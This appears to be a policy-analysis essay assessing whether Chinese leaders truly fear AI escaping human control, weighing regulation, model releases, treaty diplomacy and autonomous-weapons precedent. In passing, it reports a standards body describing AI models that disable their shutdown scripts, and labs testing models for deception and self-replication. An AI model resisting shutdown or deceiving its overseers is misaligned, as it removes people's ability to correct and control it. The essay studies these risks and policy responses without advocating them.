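| Release decisions | Delays for dangerous models | Blocks on models that fail political tests | Open releases that win users |
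| Treaty offers | Mutual limits with inspections | Agreements that protect sovereignty | Forums that China leads |

On the whole, the evidence on spending fits positioning best, but it is incomplete because the government has published no total for research on controlling advanced AI. State support for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models for deception and self-replication, is evidence of real fear. The treatment of CnAISDA is evidence against it, because in October 2025 the association still had no resources of its own, or even a Chinese-language website, according to Elmgren and colleagues, although an official of the state planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it. Geopolitechs expected the organisation that became WAICO to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The promises that include figures are for training and aid.

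China's binding rules on AI are consistent with officials' fear of losing political control. The CAC's 2025 standard puts violations of "core socialist values" first in its list of risks. China Media Project points out that ten of the 17 companies that had signed the domestic safety pledges contributed to the standard. Those companies therefore knew that "AI safety" had a political meaning when they promised it. Regulators have also moved beyond censorship, finalising rules for human-like AI in April 2026 that cover addiction and effects on minors, according to Sheehan on ChinaTalk. So far, only voluntary frameworks and guidelines cover loss of control.

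Chinese companies' release decisions are hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of AI escaping control. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 all came out with full weights, which the Chinese commentator Zhou Li presents as a strength and a challenge to American companies' closed business model. The government is not known to have stopped any such release because of extreme risk. The new export controls may change this, but Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's forum that it was unclear whether the discussions behind them came from concern about alignment or about leaking know-how. The releases fit well with the view that the statements are positioning. They also fit well with the view that officials fear for political control, since a model that foreigners run abroad does little to weaken censorship in China.

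China's treaty offers are also more consistent with diplomatic positioning than with fear of AI. China founded WAICO, but that body has no known inspection powers. China has not publicly offered to accept mutual limits on frontier models, and its talks with Washington have produced vaguer promises. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's account of the meeting adds little detail. China may have offered more in private.

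No explanation fits all the evidence. Positioning does not explain Xi's January remark to the Politburo, or why the *People's Daily* published a dialogue with Zeng on superintelligence for Chinese readers the same month. Censorship does not explain why TC260 described models that disable their shutdown scripts. The idea that China's leaders urgently fear AI escaping control fits the record worst. A milder fear fits much better, because leaders who think the danger is real but some years away would act much as China's leaders do now.

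### How far a statement should shift belief

A simple calculation shows why words and costly acts deserve such different weight. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China's leaders are "serious", meaning that they would accept a substantial cost to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. The observer then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the leaders were serious, and how likely if they were not. The ratio of those two likelihoods determines how far belief should move:

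new odds = old odds × (likelihood if serious ÷ likelihood if not serious)

A 40 percent chance means odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67.

| Evidence | Likelihood if serious | Likelihood if not serious | Ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about keeping AI under control | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 46% |
| Export controls on strong models | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 47% |
| A law that blocks a leading company's dangerous model | 30% | 3% | 10 | 87% |
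| No such law so far | 70% | 97% | 0.7 | 32% |

The speech raises the estimated probability that leaders are worried about AI safety by only six points, because leaders who did not mean it would probably give it too. The law raises the estimate by 47 points, because almost nobody would pass it without being worried. Export controls may cost China a great deal, but they barely change the estimate because they also serve economic aims. An act is strong evidence of worry only if leaders who were not worried would have good reason to avoid it.

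An observer who takes account of both the speech and the missing law ends up at about 38 percent, close to the starting point.

Speeches that repeat an approved phrase are not independent evidence, so the later ones add little. A reader who saw 13 such speeches in a list of quotations and mistakenly treated them as independent would go from 40 to about 95 percent confident that the leaders are sincere. These figures would differ for someone who starts with a different belief or thinks that insincere leaders would seldom warn about loss of control.

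### The generative AI rules as a precedent

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, before the Politburo called later that month for attention both to developing AGI and to preventing risks. The final rules followed in July. Because the draft came first, the rules are not a simple case of a Politburo statement turning into law.

The rules also became weaker after the Politburo mentioned risk. The draft required training data and a model's outputs to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final version was significantly less restrictive. This change fits the part of the Politburo's sentence about development better than the part about risk, but the Politburo may not have caused it, since companies and other ministries also had reasons to want looser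 rules.

An earlier Party document makes a better precedent. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online, and on deepfakes. Sheehan identifies it as the first Party policy document to do so, and his dates allow a comparison with the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight:

| Party's call | Binding rule | Time taken |
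|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, December 2020 | December 2021 | About 13 months |
| Deepfakes, December 2020 | November 2022 | Just under 24 months |
| AI safety oversight, July 2024 | None on extreme risk by early December 2026 | More than 28 months so far |

Formal Party decisions can predict binding rules, and judging by these two cases, a rule on extreme risk is overdue. But two cases are a small sample, and both concerned online information, which the CAC knows best. The Party had also been worrying about recommendation algorithms since 2017, about four years before the rule on them. TC260 first described AI escaping human control in September 2024, so a rule on the same timetable would arrive in 2028.

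The government's past treatment of internet companies also suggests that a period of light regulation can end suddenly. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first left these companies alone as long as they censored content, but later cracked down on financial, social and political risks all at once. He expects something similar for AI. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that policy has alternated between control and growth, depending on how strong leaders think China's technology and economy are. If so, a warning from Xi is more likely to produce strict rules when leaders think China has caught up than when they fear falling behind.

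### The 2018 position on autonomous weapons

China's position on autonomous weapons is an example of a promise that sounds strong but rules out very little. At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, the Chinese delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China's position paper that month defined the term very narrowly, to cover only weapons that operate without human intervention during the whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on using it would barely restrict an army.

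In a 2022 paper for the same talks, China still proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. In December 2023, it abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons.

Meanwhile, the armed forces continued to pursue military AI. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) notes that the 2019 defence white paper made "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, a formal objective. She finds little evidence in public military doctrine of anyone pressing for restraint. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the military displayed unmanned combat aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines.

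This does not prove that China broke its word, because the 2018 position allowed development and the public does not know whether any of the weapons on parade can choose and attack a target without human approval. It does show that China can call for a ban while running a large weapons programme, if it defines the banned weapons narrowly enough. A promise to keep AI "under human control" could similarly restrict little if officials define control loosely.

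The precedent is less useful for predicting how China will treat civilian AI, because armies respond to rival armies, and the United States has developed autonomous systems while opposing a binding ban. *Qiushi* now warns that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict and that international law is poorly suited to autonomous weapons. It proposes a long-term dialogue, which is weaker than the ban China supported in 2018.

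### The strongest published cases

Sheehan's 2024 article makes the best argument that the concern is real, because it relies on a sequence of events rather than a single quotation: the scientists' warnings from about 2020, the expert committee's text of 2021 and the Third Plenum's call in 2024. Sheehan left open what the leaders meant, but named two signs that would show how serious they were: stronger institutions for frontier safety, and regulations that use those institutions' tests. CnAISDA and the standards group under Zhou Bowen partly meet the first condition, but no binding rule yet uses such tests.

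*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. That inference goes well beyond the plan, which also lists financial anomalies. Still, the plan gives local governments a reason to prepare, which a speech abroad would not.

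Lee argues that China's main debate is between control and speed, rather than between safety and speed as in the United States. In her account, the state security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China want control, the state planning agency and the industry ministry want rapid adoption, and the people worried about frontier risks have far less institutional power than either group. She also questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. Chinese developers worry more about breaking content rules than about future dangers, because a political mistake could end their business.

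Her account explains most of the binding rules and why the scientists' proposals have had so little effect on them. But it relies heavily on Chen's essay, which mainly reflects his own ministry's work. Her question about Xi also matters less for runaway AI, which would escape the Party's control too.

A ChinaFile contributor reports that some critics distrust Beijing's diplomacy altogether, arguing that China has a long history of dissembling in arms control and military communication. The contributor concedes that they may be right, but thinks a narrow agreement is still possible, for example on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Verification would matter more than sincerity in such an agreement, though the contributor warns that verifying compliance would be difficult.

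### Western words and Western conduct

Defenders of China can reply that Western statements are also weak predictors of practice. The United States also signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials later mocked AI safety, Gewirtz told ChinaTalk, and the administration became interested in it only after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration then issued an executive order that set up 30 days of voluntary checks before a model's release, according to ChinaFile. Western developers have not been reliable either, as Elmgren and colleagues found compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy around the world.

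Broken promises are not peculiar to China, but that does not make Chinese promises any more reliable. China and the United States also fall short in different ways. Chinese companies face far more binding rules, but Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that their testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" in American laboratories. He suggested that complying with government rules left Chinese companies less inclined to add voluntary tests, while American companies had put more effort into voluntary testing because they had few rules to follow.

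Chinese and American reactions to proposals for a slowdown were also more alike than official statements implied. Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technology and policy experts were sceptical, similar to the reaction in the United States. They also point out that Dario Amodei had combined his proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, which Beijing was bound to answer. Its anger is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a proposal without such an attack.

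Washington and Beijing differ most clearly in their actions against particular models. In June 2026, Washington removed Anthropic's best models for twenty days, which did real harm to a leading American company. Beijing is not known to have done anything equivalent.
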